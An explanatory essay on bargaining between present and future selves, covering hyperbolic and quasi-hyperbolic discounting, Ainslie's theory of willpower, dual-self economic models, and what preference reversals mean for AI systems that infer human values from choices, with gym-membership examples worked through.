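# Bargaining between present and future selves, and what AI systems should infer about a person's values

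## Preference reversal and the problem it poses for learning from choices

People often plan one thing and choose another when the moment comes. Someone buys a gym membership, intending to use it, and then stays at home. Economists, psychologists and philosophers have studied this pattern since at least the 1950s, and many of them treat a person as a series of *successive selves*, the same person at different times, whose interests partly conflict. Some theories describe willpower as a bargain among these selves, and others as a contest between a far-sighted party and a short-sighted one. The subject now matters to computer science too, because engineers build AI systems that infer what people value from what they do, and joining a gym and never going suggest different values.

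In *Paying Not to Go to the Gym*, DellaVigna and Malmendier (2006) followed 7,752 members of three New England health clubs over three years. Members could pay a flat monthly fee or buy a ten-visit pass at $10 a visit. Those who chose a monthly contract at more than $70 went 4.3 times a month on average, so each visit cost them over $17. They would have saved about $600 over a membership by using passes instead. Users predicted that they would go 9.50 times a month, but they actually went 4.17 times.

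Weak self-control is only one possible reason for choosing the contract. Members may have been swayed by a pushy salesman, or they may have expected to falter and wanted a flat fee precisely because it makes the next visit free. But neither explanation accounts for why people were so wrong about how often they would go. DellaVigna and Malmendier think overconfidence fits best, whether about future self-control or about how efficiently people would get such chores done. They also warn about inferring preferences from contracts. An analyst who saw only the sign-ups and assumed that members knew their own habits would have concluded that they exercised at least twice a week.

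### Three ways to discount the future

To *discount* a future reward is to give it less weight because it is delayed. A discount function, d(t), gives the weight on a reward that is t periods away. Three such functions are the most common in the literature.

*Exponential discounting* sets d(t) = γᵗ, where γ is between 0 and 1, so each further day of delay shrinks the weight by the same proportion. *Hyperbolic discounting* sets d(t) = 1/(1 + kt), where a larger k means more impatience. The first day of delay reduces the weight much more than the hundredth does, so value rises steeply as a reward comes near. *Quasi-hyperbolic discounting*, or the β-δ model, approximates that shape with simpler mathematics. Its weights are 1, βδ, βδ², βδ³ and so on, so each period of delay multiplies the weight by δ, and everything that is not immediate is also multiplied once by β. *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic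 Discounting* (Laibson, 1997) applied this formula to the selves of a single consumer. Phelps and Pollak had devised it in 1968 to describe how one generation weighs the welfare of the next.

The differences show up in a typical self-control problem, a choice between a *smaller-sooner* and a *larger-later* reward. Suppose the first is worth 50, and the second is worth 80 and arrives a day later. The table gives their discounted values ten days before the smaller reward arrives and on the day it arrives. The β and δ are the ones Laibson used to draw his curve; the other parameters are chosen for round numbers.

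| Discounting | Ten days ahead (sooner vs later) | On the day (sooner vs later) |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential, γ = 0.5 | 0.049 vs 0.039 | 50 vs 40 |
| Hyperbolic, k = 1 | 4.5 vs 6.7 | 50 vs 40 |
| Quasi-hyperbolic, β = 0.6, δ = 0.99 | 27.1 vs 43.0 | 50 vs 47.5 |

The exponential discounter in the top row is extremely impatient but consistent, and chooses the smaller reward at every distance. The other two plan to wait for the 80 but then take the 50, a switch called a *preference reversal*. Only the date is different; neither reward has changed, and the person has learned nothing new. The hyperbolic discounter switches when the smaller reward is two-thirds of a day away, and the quasi-hyperbolic discounter switches when it becomes immediate.

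Preferences about unpleasant work reverse in the same way. O'Donoghue and Rabin (1999), in *Doing It Now or Later*, imagine a choice between seven hours of unpleasant work on April 1 and eight hours on April 15. They suggest that virtually everyone would pick the seven hours if asked in February, but that most people would put the work off if asked on April 1. The β-δ model can explain this reversal. In February both dates lie in the future, so β multiplies both options and cancels out, and seven hours is better than eight. On April 1 the seven hours count in full while the eight count for only 8β (leaving δ aside), so anyone with a β below 7/8 delays.

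Strotz (1956), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, gave the classic explanation of why exponential discounting never leads to preference reversal. A consumer who in 1956 divides spending between 1957 and 1958 will keep to that division when 1957 arrives only if 1958 still matters as much, relative to 1957, as it did before. The ratio of discount weights d(s + 1)/d(s) must therefore not depend on s, the distance to the nearer date, since s shrinks as time passes. If the ratio is always the same number γ, each extra period multiplies the weight by γ, so the discount function must be γᵗ. Any other function will lead the consumer to revise some plan. Strotz called the exponential case "the harmony case".

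He argued that discounting upsets plans only when the weight a person gives a date depends on how far away it is, because that distance changes as time passes. A man may care more about champagne on September 26 because it is his birthday, but that weight is the same in March as in August, so it doesn't upset his plans.

Experiments on people and animals mostly favour roughly hyperbolic discount curves. The pure hyperbola falls off more slowly at long delays than its β-δ approximation. Ainslie (2012), in *Pure Hyperbolic Discount Curves Predict “Eyes Open” Self-Control*, bases a theory of willpower on that difference, through the effect it has on *bundling*, or choosing for a series of similar occasions at once.

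### One visit to the gym

*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) reduces the gym problem to a single visit. Joining is worth −1, exercising one period later is worth −16, and the benefit one period after that is worth 30. Going home is worth 0 and is possible before or after joining. The person discounts hyperbolically with k = 1, so the weights on the three periods are 1, 1/2 and 1/3.

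At the start, joining and then exercising is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = −1 − 8 + 10 = 1. Going home is worth 0, and joining and then going home is worth −1, so the best plan is to join and exercise. One period later, the person is at the gym and has already paid the fee. Exercising immediately is now worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, while going home is worth 0, so the person now prefers to go home. This reversal could have been calculated in advance.

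What happens next depends on how the person handles the conflict, and Skalse and Abate define three types.

A *naive* agent does not foresee the reversal. At each step it works out the best plan from there, takes the first action, and assumes it will carry out the rest. It joins because it expects to exercise, and then it goes home. Judged from the starting point, this is the worst available outcome, because the agent has paid 1 and got nothing for it.

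A *sophisticated* agent reasons backwards. It knows that it would go home once it got to the gym, so joining would mean paying 1 to go home later. It can go home now for free, so it never joins.

The *resolute* agent chooses the plan that looks best at the start and carries it out whatever it later prefers. It joins and exercises, so it gets the value of 1 that the other two miss.

Skalse and Abate prove that with exponential discounting, the naive, sophisticated and resolute policies are all the same as the optimal policy. This is a large part of why economists and engineers like to assume exponential discounting.

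Strotz had already described the first two types. He called the person who fails to notice the conflict a "spendthrift"; the person who notices it can either plan around future disobedience or try to bind the later self. Binding requires a *commitment device*, an arrangement that removes a later option or makes it less attractive. In the single-visit gym example, a fine of 2 for going home after joining would be enough. Exercise at −1 would then beat going home at −2, so the sophisticated agent could safely join, and nobody would ever pay the fine. Only someone who expects to falter has a reason to want such a device, so O'Donoghue and Rabin read the existence of alcohol clinics and Christmas savings clubs as evidence of sophistication. As evidence of the opposite, they point to smokers who keep predicting that they will have the will to quit tomorrow. They conclude that people are a mix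 of both types, which fits the gym members' forecasts reasonably well.

Unlike the definitions of the other agents, the definition of the resolute agent does not explain how anyone manages to be one, and Strotz thought it was not rational to stick to an old plan merely because it once looked best. Yet people do sometimes go to the gym when they would rather not, even with no fine for skipping it. Theories of willpower try to explain how they do this.

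### What a choice reveals

Economists have long inferred people's values from their behaviour, an approach called *revealed preference*. On this view, if someone could have had either the apple or the cake and took the cake, they valued the cake more. The approach is attractive for AI because people are often bad at putting what they want into words. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) gives the example of a traveller who tells an AI agent to book the cheapest flight and gets one with a very long layover.

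In one experiment, 267 participants chose between 13 pairs of lotteries, then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose on their behalf. One copy of the language model Claude Opus 4.5 received a person's choices, another received the same person's instructions, and both predicted what that person would pick from 13 new pairs. Predictions were 74% accurate with the choices and 71% accurate with the instructions. Two past choices were enough to match the accuracy of the full instructions. So choices do carry information that people struggle to state. But the lotteries involved risk without delay, so the experiment didn't test whether people change their minds as a reward gets closer.

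An AI system that infers what a person values from choices, ratings or statements is a *value learner*. One standard method is *inverse reinforcement learning*. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes a reward function, which gives a score to each thing that might happen, and the system learns by trial and error to earn a high score. This works for chess, where winning is easy to score, but works badly for tasks like cleaning a table, because nobody knows quite how to write the score. In inverse reinforcement learning, the system instead watches someone act and looks for the reward function that would make those actions sensible. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe what they believe is the largest published use of the method, in which Google Maps learned route preferences from 110 million trips and improved the quality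 of its routes by 16 to 24 percent.

Chatbots learn from people in a related way. Human raters compare answers, and training pushes the model toward the ones they prefer. According to *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026), this method also rests on revealed preference. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) points out that it assumes raters choose rationally and in line with their long-term aims.

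To infer values from actions, any value learner needs a *behavioural model*, an account of how values produce choices. Under the usual model, people pick the best option most of the time, make big mistakes less often than small ones, and discount the future exponentially. These assumptions are probably harmless for drivers choosing a route, since the costs and benefits of a trip all fall within the same hour or so.

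Suppose a learner with that model watches the three gym-goers. The resolute agent joins and exercises. An exponential discounter with the same rewards and a γ above about 0.59 would do the same, so the learner could infer roughly the right rewards and miss only the inner conflict. The sophisticated agent stays away, as would a person who cared little about fitness. The naive agent joins and then leaves, which is the strangest case because it would be pure waste for a consistent chooser. The learner could treat this as a mistake or infer that the person enjoys buying gym memberships.

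All three agents have the same rewards and discount curves. A better behavioural model would help, and researchers have built some, but Skalse and Abate also prove limits on *identifiability*, meaning what can be inferred even from unlimited data.

### Two questions

A learner could infer the values of the self who joined, for whom exercise was worth the trouble, or those of the self in the gym, for whom it was not. It could also try to remove the discounting and add up the rewards, −1, −16 and 30. The sum is 13, strongly in favour of going, but this method assumes that the person's impatience was never part of what they valued. Davey (2018), in *Cognitive Biases and AI Value Alignment*, reports an example from the AI researcher Owain Evans that makes this assumption harder to accept. Someone has promised to clean the house, gets a last-minute invitation to a party, and goes. They might be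 biased, or they might equally value living for the moment, and the behaviour is the same either way.

The other question is whether acting on the inferred values favours one of the person's interests over another. Economists usually defer to what the consumer wants, but Strotz concluded that this principle, consumer sovereignty, "has no meaning" here, because the person over time is in effect many people. O'Donoghue and Rabin acknowledge that a change in behaviour may help some selves and hurt others. They find the long-run perspective a natural basis for judgment in most situations, but they try to minimise their reliance on it by looking for changes that are better from every self's perspective.

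There is one such change in the single-visit gym example. Talking the naive agent out of joining saves the first self a fee of 1 and leaves the later selves no worse off. Getting the agent to exercise does more good by the first self's valuation, and even more for the self who enjoys the 30, but the self at the gym gets −1 instead of the 0 it would get by going home.

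## Ainslie's theory of willpower as a bargain among successive selves

George Ainslie, an American psychiatrist, has argued since the 1970s that people resist temptation by bargaining with themselves. At Harvard he designed the first experiments to demonstrate hyperbolic discounting. He calls his approach *picoeconomics*, meaning micro-micro-economics, because he treats one person's motives as an economist treats traders in a market.

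Ainslie calls the parties to this bargain *interests*. An interest is the set of mental habits that a particular reward sustains, much as the petroleum interest in politics consists of the people who profit from oil. In *The Dangers of Willpower*, Ainslie (1999) explains that someone who likes both chocolate and vanilla ice cream doesn't have two separate interests, because while they want chocolate they gain nothing by guarding against a later switch to vanilla. A dieter does have two, because they gain by making ice cream harder to get while it is far away and by finding a way around the diet once it is close. Successive selves differ in which of these interests is dominant.

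A commitment device is one way to keep to a diet. Ainslie wants to explain the harder case, where a dieter turns down ice cream that is in front of them, even though they are free to eat it and know how good it would taste.

### Adding up a series of rewards

Ainslie begins with four rewards of 10, arriving after 10, 20, 30 and 40 units of time. He picks a hyperbolic curve (k = 0.9) and an exponential one (γ = 0.794) that both put the first reward at 1.0. The hyperbolic discounter values the others at 0.53, 0.36 and 0.27, so the whole series is worth 2.15. The exponential discounter values them at 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001, for a total of 1.11. Ten such rewards are worth 3.08 to the hyperbolic discounter but still 1.11 to the exponential one, who would value a series of any length at less than 1.2.

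This difference matters because a person who chooses for a whole series may decide differently from one who chooses for a single occasion. The gym example can be extended to show how, though the extension is only an illustration and comes from neither Ainslie nor Skalse and Abate. Suppose a member with k = 1 is standing in the gym, and the same choice will come up every week. Exercise costs 16 immediately and brings a benefit of 30 a day later. With time measured in days, the visits have these values today:

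| Visit | Cost, discounted | Benefit, discounted | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | −16 | 30/2 = 15 | −1 |
| In 7 days | −16/8 = −2 | 30/9 = 3.33 | +1.33 |
| In 14 days | −16/15 = −1.07 | 30/16 = 1.88 | +0.81 |
| In 21 days | −16/22 = −0.73 | 30/23 = 1.30 | +0.58 |

Today's visit alone is worth −1, so the member goes home. But today's and next week's visits are worth +0.33 together, and all four visits are worth +1.72. Today's visit is the only one with a negative value, because its effort is immediate. A member who had to choose once for the whole month would exercise.

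Bundling would not help an exponential discounter. If today's visit is worth −1 to them, next week's is worth −γ⁷, so each further visit makes the total worse.

The β-δ model is a harder case for Ainslie. With β = 0.5 and δ = 0.99 per day, today's visit is worth −1.15 and next week's adds about 6.4, so bundling works even better than with the hyperbola. Ainslie gets a total of only 1.11 for the β-δ model because he uses a steep δ that removes 90 percent of a reward's value every ten periods. He accepts that a β-δ discounter with a patient δ could bundle successfully, but he objects that nobody is born with such patience. Infants and animals discount steeply, and adults learn to be patient, so a theory that starts from a patient δ assumes much of what it should explain. This is a fair point about where patience comes from, but it does not show that an adult who is already patient about distant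 things needs a pure hyperbola to bundle.

In *Willpower with and without effort*, Ainslie (2021) reports that in some studies of financial choices, an exponential curve fits about half of adults better than a hyperbolic one. He supposes that these adults discounted hyperbolically as children and have since learned to compensate. That may be right, but it means that exponential choices by adults can't count against his theory, which makes the theory harder to test.

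In *Is resolve mainly about resisting hyperbolic discounting?* (2021), Ross doubts that delay is the main problem. Animals in the wild seldom face options that differ only in timing, and waiting is risky, so apparent impatience may be caution. Ainslie replies that animals discount hyperbolically even in repeated trials with delays of a few seconds, and that people do so when they imagine rewards that are certain to arrive.

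### "Just this once"

In real life, the gym member can also skip today and start next week, because nobody makes them choose for the whole month. If one later visit is at stake, that plan is worth 1.33, against 0.33 for going both times. Skipping only today is better by exactly 1, however long the series. Next week, when the effort is immediate again, the same exception will be just as attractive, so the member could put off starting for years.

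Ainslie thinks people's uncertainty about their own future behavior ties today's choice to later ones. People who have lapsed before do not know what they will do next week, and they predict it partly from what they see themselves do now, so today's choice becomes a *test case*. Someone who skips the gym today becomes less confident that they will go next week, and so loses some of the value they had been expecting from future visits.

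In the gym example, going today is worse than skipping by 1, and next week's visit is worth 1.33. If only that visit is at stake, going today must raise its probability by at least 1/1.33, or 0.75, to be worthwhile. If three later visits are at stake, they are together worth 2.72, and going today has to raise the probability of each by only 0.37. With ten later visits, the required increase is 0.21.

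The incentive to go today depends on how much going raises the probability of later visits. A member who has a 10 percent chance of going next week after skipping today, and a 90 percent chance after going, gains 0.8, which is enough even if only one later visit is at stake. But a member who has a 60 percent chance of going next week even after skipping today can gain at most 0.4. The more confident members are that they will go next week despite a lapse, the less they can lose by skipping today.

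The member's forecast affects the choice, and the choice affects the next forecast. Ainslie calls this loop *recursive self-prediction*. His website, Picoeconomics, also uses a gym example, in which you may go only if you expect to keep going, and will keep expecting to only if you see yourself go. He finds similar loops in things people only partly control. Someone who notices signs of panic may panic more, and an insomniac's hopes of falling asleep can affect whether they do.

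Ainslie thinks a thought experiment named after his colleague John Monterosso shows the loop most clearly. A smoker who is trying to quit craves a cigarette. An angel tells her that she will smoke a pack a day from tomorrow, whether or not she smokes this one. She now has no reason to hold out. She would also have no reason if the angel told her instead that she will never smoke again after today, whatever she does now, since one cigarette will do her almost no harm. The same is true for any fixed amount in between. Refusing the cigarette is worth the effort only while her future smoking is in doubt. In the gym example, the angel's announcement would reduce the rise in probability to zero, leaving only the −1.

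Ainslie concludes that the cigarette matters as a precedent, not through any physical effect on later choices. The story doesn't quite establish this, because an angel who fixes the smoker's future also blocks every physical route from one cigarette to the next, such as a renewed craving. The story therefore can't show which route matters in ordinary life. But Ainslie also cites a 1977 experiment in which alcoholics craved more drink when they believed they had drunk alcohol, while the alcohol itself did not have that effect.

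### A prisoner's dilemma without revenge

Ainslie compares the relation among successive selves to a *prisoner's dilemma*, a game in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. If they play repeatedly, cooperation can last, because a player who defects in one round can expect the other to retaliate in the next.

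The gym member's successive selves have similar preferences. Today's self would most like to skip today and have the later selves go (1.33 with one later visit). Its second choice is for all of them to go (0.33), which it prefers to none of them going (0). Next week's self will rank its own options the same way. Ainslie also compares the arrangement to the way countries with nuclear weapons hold back from first use for fear that nuclear war would become normal.

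Unlike a rival country, a future self can't take revenge. The philosopher Michael Bratman raised this objection in the 1990s, and the commentators Maglio and Hershfield raised it again in 2021, proposing the dictator game as a better comparison. In that game, one player decides how to divide something and the other has no say. Ainslie concedes that the bargain is not a classic repeated prisoner's dilemma, but he thinks the threat works in much the same way without revenge. A recovering alcoholic who takes a drink damages her confidence that she will stay sober, and without that confidence she has little reason to stay sober tonight. Ainslie rejects the dictator game because it lumps all the future selves into one, when each of them will face its own temptation and look ahead to the next.

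Ainslie once illustrated the idea with a roomful of people, who took turns choosing between a dollar for themselves and ten cents for everyone in the room. If thirty people all take the dollar, each ends up with $1, and if they all choose the ten cents, each ends up with $3. A player who chooses the ten cents gives up ninety, so the choice pays only if it leads more than nine later players to do the same. Ainslie says that it pays if, and only if, the player expects later players to choose likewise, but strictly that isn't enough, because if they would have chosen the ten cents anyway, the player earns more by taking the dollar.

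### Personal rules and bright lines

People tell themselves that they go to the gym on Tuesdays, or that they don't drink before nine in the evening, and rarely work out probabilities when they have to choose. Ainslie calls such a policy a *personal rule* and describes it as a truce between present and future selves. The rule determines which choices count as test cases, and the person keeps it because breaking it would make them less confident of keeping it later.

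People can argue over the terms of a personal rule, as they can with other truces. Ainslie imagines an alcoholic who reasons that a drink on New Year's Eve would not threaten the rest of the year. That might be true, but she could use the same reasoning to excuse a drink on her birthday, a friend's birthday, or Saturdays. Some exceptions are harmless because they don't change what the person expects to do next time. A runner who stays in during a storm will still expect to run tomorrow, but has less reason to expect that after staying in because they didn't feel like running. Temptation therefore depends a good deal on how plausible the available excuse is, as well as on how close the reward is.

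The safest rules follow a *bright line*, a boundary so distinct from any alternative that the person can't easily propose moving it. The line between some smoking and none is bright, but there is no such line for food or money, since everyone has to eat and spend, and one diet or budget looks much like another. Ainslie thinks this is why most smokers and about half of alcoholics eventually quit, while only 5 percent of overweight dieters keep the weight off. These figures fit his account, but they come from separate studies of very different problems, and hunger may explain the dieters' failures just as well.

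A person can also adopt a rule for valuing the future in general. Someone who competes with others over money may decide to discount at a constant rate, as a bank does, and can keep to this rule as long as it doesn't require so much patience that they regularly give in to temptation. After enough practice, this may feel like a natural way to see the future. On this account, a person can choose consistently even though their underlying preferences still reverse.

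In a commentary published with Ainslie's 2021 article, Setman and Kelly suggest that people learned to bargain with each other before they learned to bargain with themselves. Someone who announces a resolution in public puts their reputation at stake, and private resolve may work the same way, with the person as their own audience. Ainslie finds this plausible, but he points out that someone living alone, like Robinson Crusoe, would still have to stop himself from eating his seed grain.

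### Resolve and suppression

For most of his career, Ainslie used "willpower" to mean only this kind of bargaining. In 2021 he divided the term in two. *Resolve* means treating the present choice as a test case, which puts more at stake in it. *Suppression* means keeping attention off the temptation, or dampening the appetite for it, without weighing it again. He compares resolve to saving an unpopular proposal in a legislature by attaching it to a larger bill that people like, and suppression to saving it by holding the floor and refusing to let the other side speak.

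Most laboratory studies of willpower measure suppression. Children who try not to eat a marshmallow look away from it or think about something else, and pigeons that earn grain by not pecking a key will turn around or peck the wall beside it. Suppression takes effort and works only for a while, because the person eventually asks whether the effort is worthwhile. Ainslie thinks that resolve has to provide the reason to continue. Resolve can make self-control almost effortless when the person is confident of keeping the rule. In studies he cites, Orthodox Jews who never smoke on the Sabbath and flight attendants who never smoke during flights reported no urge to smoke at those times and strong urges at others.

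Massin and Gauchot (2021), in *Resolve is always effortful*, accept the division but say that Ainslie misdescribes these smokers. In their view, the smokers now have a habit, which is the stable result of past resolve, and are no longer using resolve itself. Ainslie agrees that such habits grow out of resolve and treats the rest as a question of word usage. He also offers a way to tell these habits from mere routine. People can drive to work by a different route without feeling that they have lapsed, but someone who skips a run wants an excuse, and a few skipped runs without one may end the habit.

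Brain imaging could in principle distinguish resolve from suppression. Suppression is associated with activity in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead, and when experimenters disrupted that region, people chose the smaller-sooner reward more often. In another experiment, people who used an outside commitment device showed less activity there, and Ainslie predicts the same for people who rely on resolve. Nobody had tested this as of his 2021 article. He suggested scanning people who keep a rule only on certain days, such as not smoking on the Sabbath, and comparing their responses to temptation on different days.

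### The harms of willpower

Because a person who stakes a great deal on each choice can lose a great deal, Ainslie regards willpower as an awkward expedient with side effects serious enough to shape people's lives.

One is legalism. When a choice matters more as a precedent than for its own results, people start to judge it as a lawyer would and stop noticing whether they are enjoying themselves. A dieter at a party may think harder about whether eating cake counts as a lapse than about whether they want any.

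Lapses also do more damage than they otherwise would. Clinicians have described an *abstinence violation effect* in drinkers, dieters and smokers, whose confidence collapses after a single lapse. The collapse can become permanent. Ainslie describes a student who tries to speak up in class and loses her nerve. If she has come to see this as a test of her courage in general rather than a small failure, trying again puts too much at risk, and it is safer to conclude "I can't talk in class". Giving up on speaking in class protects her resolve elsewhere. Ainslie calls these abandoned areas *lapse districts*, and he thinks some addictions persist for this reason. Alcoholics Anonymous asks its members to admit that they are helpless against drink, which removes any room to bargain over exceptions. The rule is very strong until someone breaks it, but after that it no longer helps them refuse the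 next drink.

People who depend on a rule have a motive not to notice when they break it. They may ignore the evidence, or redescribe what they did so that it doesn't count. This preserves their confidence for a time, but weakens the rule and distorts their view of themselves.

A rule may defeat temptation and still not serve the person well. According to *Picoeconomics*, the rules that attract the most support are the ones that are easiest to check. A strict diet may therefore beat a policy of eating until you are no longer hungry, which leaves more room for excuses, even if the looser policy would make for a better life. Taken far enough, this reliance on strict rules becomes compulsion, as with a miser who can no longer spend money on anything. In *Will as Intertemporal Bargaining*, Ainslie and Monterosso therefore separate two possible meanings of rationality, which are being consistent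 and getting what one would choose from the greatest distance in time. The miser is consistent, but may not have the life he would have chosen from that distance.

### Evidence or cause?

In a review of Ainslie's 2001 book *Breakdown of Will*, Scott-Kakures raises a philosophical objection to the idea of a test case, taken from Bratman's essay "Planning and Temptation". If I turned down a drink yesterday and face the same choice today, I can infer from yesterday's choice that I will probably turn this one down too. But this only predicts what I will do, and I was trying to decide what to do.

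*Prediction and Decision* (2026) uses a match to illustrate the difference between predicting and deciding. A player can expect to lose because of evidence that the opponent is stronger, but deciding to lose requires seeing some advantage in it. That evidence helps predict what the player will do without giving the player a reason to do it, so a test case that supplies only such evidence seems to give nobody a reason to abstain.

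The objection is clearly right about some cases. Suppose a gym member's chance of going next week is 0.8 higher after going this week than after skipping, but half of this difference exists only because spells of good health last for several weeks. Going today is then strong evidence of going next week, but it raises the chance by only 0.4. That increase is worth 0.53, which is less than the 1 the member loses by going today. A member who counted the full 0.8 would go at a net loss, because they would be treating evidence of good health as an effect of going.

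This is the issue in Newcomb's problem. Before you choose, a reliable predictor puts a large prize in a closed box only if it predicts that you will take that box alone and leave a small prize in an open box beside it. Taking only the closed box is evidence that the large prize is there, but can't cause it to be there. Ainslie says that people who avoid a temptation show that they are the kind of person who avoids it, even if they avoid it in order to show this. This explains how an action can remain good evidence when people know they are acting to produce that evidence, but not why they should want to produce it.

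The rest of Ainslie's theory has a better answer. Today's visit leaves a memory, which next week's self will use to judge how likely the later visits are. If they seem likely, there is more to lose by skipping, so next week's self has a stronger incentive to go. Today's choice thus helps cause the later ones, because the later selves treat it as evidence. Next week's self uses its prediction to work out how valuable the later visits are, then decides whether to give up 1 to protect them. People often reason this way. As *Self Prediction in Practical Reasoning* (2020) points out, someone may expect to behave badly when provoked, and plan for it, without thinking of the bad behaviour as an illness outside their direct control.

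So the simple version of the objection fails, provided the person counts only the effect that today's choice really has. Scott-Kakures also asks the harder question of whether bargaining alone can give someone a rational basis for expecting to keep abstaining. Suppose the gym member knows that next week's visit will be the last. With no later visits at stake, they can foresee skipping it whatever they do today, so they have no reason to go today either. The same reasoning works backwards through any series with a known end, if the member can predict their own choices perfectly.

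An open-ended series is more promising. A member who believes that they will keep going as long as they never skip a week, and that a single skip would end the habit, has good reason to go every week. A member who is convinced that they will never keep it up has no reason to go today. Both beliefs come true, even though the two members have the same rewards and the same discount curve. The theory explains how either pattern sustains itself, but it doesn't give a person stuck in the bad one a reason to expect the good one. Ainslie accepts much of this. He says that under his account, a person's choice can't be predicted from their prior incentives alone, and he thinks economists have avoided the account for that reason.

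Bratman (2005) suggests that the rational choice may sometimes depend more on the policy a person has already adopted than on how they rank the options at the moment. That would justify the resolute agent, who goes to the gym because that was the plan, without requiring any forecast. Ainslie replies to philosophers who rely on settled plans that people sometimes reconsider with the temptation in full view and still refuse. A policy of not reconsidering can't explain how they do this.

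## Economic models of a divided self

Ainslie's bargain is between a person's selves at different times. Many economists instead model a person as having a far-sighted self and a short-sighted self at the same moment, and ask what the first must give up to restrain the second. Others model a single decision-maker for whom temptation is a burden, or successive selves with poor memories.

### The planner and the doer

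Richard Thaler once took away a bowl of cashews that his dinner guests were eating before the meal, and the guests were glad. Standard economics can't explain their reaction, because anyone who wants no more cashews can stop eating them. In an article for Chicago Booth, the business school where he teaches, Thaler explains it with a model he and Hersh Shefrin published in 1981.

The model has one *planner*, who cares about the person's whole life, and a series of *doers*, who each live for one moment. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2017) describes the doer as myopic in its explanation of Thaler's Nobel prize. A doer's utility, Z(c, θ), depends on its consumption, c, and on a parameter, θ, that the planner controls. Left alone, the doer spends everything available to it. A higher θ makes it want less but also enjoy less, as guilt does. The planner sets each θ to maximise V(Z₁, Z₂,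 …), which depends on the utilities of all the doers. *Dynamic Inconsistency and Self-Control*, by Bénabou and Pycia, describes θ as shorthand for whatever rewards, punishments and rules the planner uses. The planner can also have the cashews taken away, which restrains the doer without guilt.

Shefrin (2025) describes Thaler and Shefrin's planner-doer model as the first formal economic model of decision-making with two systems. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman later made the idea famous as fast and slow thinking, and Kleinberg and colleagues have used a similar split to model people who scroll through recommended posts. Thaler and Shefrin's model covers only saving and spending, and it does not specify how the planner and the doer settle their conflict.

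### What a choice of menu reveals

Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, don't divide the person at all. They imagine someone who chooses a restaurant in the morning, when she isn't hungry, and a meal at lunchtime, when she is. Each meal x has a commitment utility u(x), which is how good it would be if it were the only thing on the menu, and a temptation utility v(x), which is how strongly it attracts her at lunchtime. The value of a menu A is

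U(A) = max [u(x) + v(x)] − max v(y),

where x and y range over the meals on the menu. At lunchtime she picks the meal with the highest u + v. If that isn't the most tempting meal, the difference in v between the two is her cost of self-control.

Suppose that a salad has u = 5 and v = 0, and a burger has u = 2 and v = 2.

| Menu | What she eats | Value of the menu |
|---|---|---|
| Salad only | Salad | 5 + 0 − 0 = 5 |
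| Burger only | Burger | 2 + 2 − 2 = 2 |
| Salad and burger | Salad, since 5 + 0 beats 2 + 2 | 5 + 0 − 2 = 3 |

She eats salad whether or not the restaurant sells burgers, but having burgers on the menu makes her worse off by 2. Her choice of restaurant in the morning reveals this loss, because she will go out of her way to reach the one without burgers. A value learner that recorded only her meals would conclude that adding burgers to every menu did her no harm.

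If the burger's v were 4, she would eat it, since 2 + 4 beats 5. The menu with both meals would be worth 6 − 4 = 2, the same as the menu with only the burger. Gul and Pesendorfer can therefore distinguish a person who resists temptation with effort from one who gives in, as long as they know how the person ranks all three menus.

Their main assumption, *set betweenness*, is that if menu A is at least as good as menu B, then the menu combining them lies between the two, as 3 lies between 5 and 2. They prove that anyone whose ranking of menus satisfies this and some standard axioms of expected utility behaves as if she used the formula. If she sometimes resists temptation, her complete ranking also determines u and v, apart from the unit and zero points of the scales. This strong identifiability result depends on the assumption that only the most tempting item matters. Gul and Pesendorfer acknowledge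 that temptations might add up, so that a table of cakes is harder to resist than one cake, but they leave such cases out.

The theory also produces preference reversals. Suppose a person can have 50 now or 80 a day later, and a little discounting gives the later reward a u of 79. The earlier reward has a u of 50, and also a v of 30 once she can have it immediately. On the day, 50 + 30 is more than 79, so she takes the 50. If she commits herself ten days ahead, neither reward tempts her, and she picks the 80. Gul and Pesendorfer insist in *Self Control, Revealed Preference and Consumption Choice* (2002) that her preferences have not changed. She always prefers to have the 80 without temptation, and to take the 50 whenever it is in front of her.

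Bénabou and Pycia show that a very different model produces the same ranking of menus. In their model, a planner and a doer compete for control of the person, as lobbyists compete for a government's favour. The doer wants the meal with the highest v, and the planner wants the one with the highest u + v. Each one's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort they exert. At lunch, the doer has 2 at stake (the burger's v of 2 against the salad's 0) and the planner has 1 (the salad's u + v of 5 against the burger's 4). The doer therefore exerts twice as much effort and wins two times out of three. In the morning, the menu with both meals is worth 1/3 × 5 + 2/3 × 2 = 3 in terms of u, the same as before.

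A woman who avoids restaurants that serve burgers may be someone who always orders the salad but finds it hard, or someone who usually orders the burger and regrets it. To tell which, an observer would need to know both her choice of restaurant, which shows that being tempted makes her worse off, and what she orders when burgers are on the menu, which shows whether she resists or gives in.

### A long-run self that pays for restraint

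Fudenberg and Levine (2006), in *A Dual Self Model of Impulse Control*, turn the planner and doer into players of a game. A patient long-run self faces a series of short-run selves, who each live for one period and care about nothing else. Both kinds of self enjoy the same things in the present and differ only in how they regard the future. In each period the long-run self moves first and can change what the short-run self wants, at a cost in utility to both. The short-run self then acts. Fudenberg and Levine prove that the outcome is the same as if one person had maximised

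Σ δᵗ⁻¹ [u(aₜ) − C(aₜ)],

where u(aₜ) is the immediate enjoyment from action aₜ and C(aₜ) is the smallest cost of getting the short-run self to take it. In the simplest version, C is a constant γ times the enjoyment that the short-run self gives up.

For the gym member from earlier, exercise has a payoff of −16 now and 30 later, so a long-run self who hardly discounts sees a gain of 14. The short-run self prefers the 0 from going home to the −16 from exercising, and overruling it lowers the total payoff by 16γ. If γ is 0.5, the reduction is 8, so the member exercises and comes out 6 ahead. If γ is 1, the reduction is 16, which is more than the gain, so the member goes home. A day earlier, the member could have committed to the visit with almost no reduction, because that day's short-run self doesn't care what happens the next day.

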